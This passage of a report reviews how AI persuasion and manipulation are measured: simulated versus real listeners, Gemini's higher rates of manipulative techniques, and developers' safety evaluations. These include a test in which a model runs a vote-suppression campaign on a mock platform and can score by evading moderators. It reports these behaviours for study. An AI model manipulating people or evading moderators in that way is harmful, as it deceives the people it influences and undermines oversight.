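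Moore and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rate how human each conversation seemed. The Bayesian version scored 81, real people scored 80, and the other two versions scored about 64. These ratings are weaker evidence than the prediction test, because a model rating the conversations may make the same errors about how people talk as the simulation does.

Simulated people can also be easier to persuade in one direction than the other. An informed simulated person that strongly opposed letting felons vote moved 92 points when GPT-5 argued in favour, but one that strongly supported it did not move when GPT-5 argued against. A persuader's score would therefore depend heavily on which side it had to argue.

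*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models and people on the same messages, taken from an online forum where people post an opinion and then confirm which replies changed their view. The models' judgments of which replies were persuasive agreed only slightly with the posters' own. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. If half of the replies had changed a mind and the models had also chosen half, the models would have agreed with the posters on 54% to 59% of the replies.

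One person may also be bad at guessing what will convince another, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that models differ from people in general. The kinds of disagreement are more informative. People responded more than models to new information, assertive language and emotional appeals, while models gave more weight to credibility, formatting and staying close to the topic. A benchmark with simulated people could therefore give a high score to a well-formatted message that wouldn't persuade a real reader. But models and people agreed on the strongest signs of a persuasive reply, so simulated people might still separate very good persuaders from very bad ones.

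A simulated person can also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini discuss policy with simulated people as well as real ones:

| Gemini's instructions | Messages with manipulative techniques, real people | Messages with manipulative techniques, simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| A goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the rates are more than twice as high with simulated people. The researchers suggest that simulated people converse differently from real ones. They note that they could prompt Gemini more adversarially when no real person would read its messages, so the prompts may also have raised the rates. The rates are rough, because the judge model agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult examples.

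One way to avoid these problems is to measure only whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* does this with a benchmark called APE, which still uses a simulated listener. The benchmark can show whether a model is willing to argue for something harmful, but not how many people it would convince.

### What developers' safety reports rest on

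Developers now use very different kinds of evidence to judge how well their models could manipulate people. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) relies on MakeMeSay alone. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games and the earlier Grok 4 won 13%, both against a version of Grok 3 Mini that did not reason before answering. xAI argues that a model that does poorly on such a simple test poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

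Grok's figure may be lower than that of OpenAI's GPT-4o only because its opponent was more careful. GPT-4o won 30% of its games in 2024 against a different defender, since Grok 3 Mini did not yet exist. A model can also fail against an artificial target and succeed with people, as o3 did in MindGames.

Anthropic was more cautious about a test of influence campaigns, calling the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and its targets were simulated. A version of its Mythos 5.1 model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests had scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher level of manipulation risk. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes the test as Anthropic ran it on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to run a campaign, for instance to discourage people from voting, on a mock social-media platform with moderators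 and opponents. A model could score higher by being better at evading moderators, even if it were no better at changing minds.

Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind tested how well it could persuade people (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). In the test, 610 people in the UK either talked to a model told to persuade them or read cards. Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but neither came near the company's warning level. The two models did not differ significantly.

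The company also counted manipulative techniques, partly in conversations with simulated people, and found that Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This count alone would have made the newer model seem more dangerous. The experiment with people found no sign that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective, although 610 participants may be too few to detect a modest increase.
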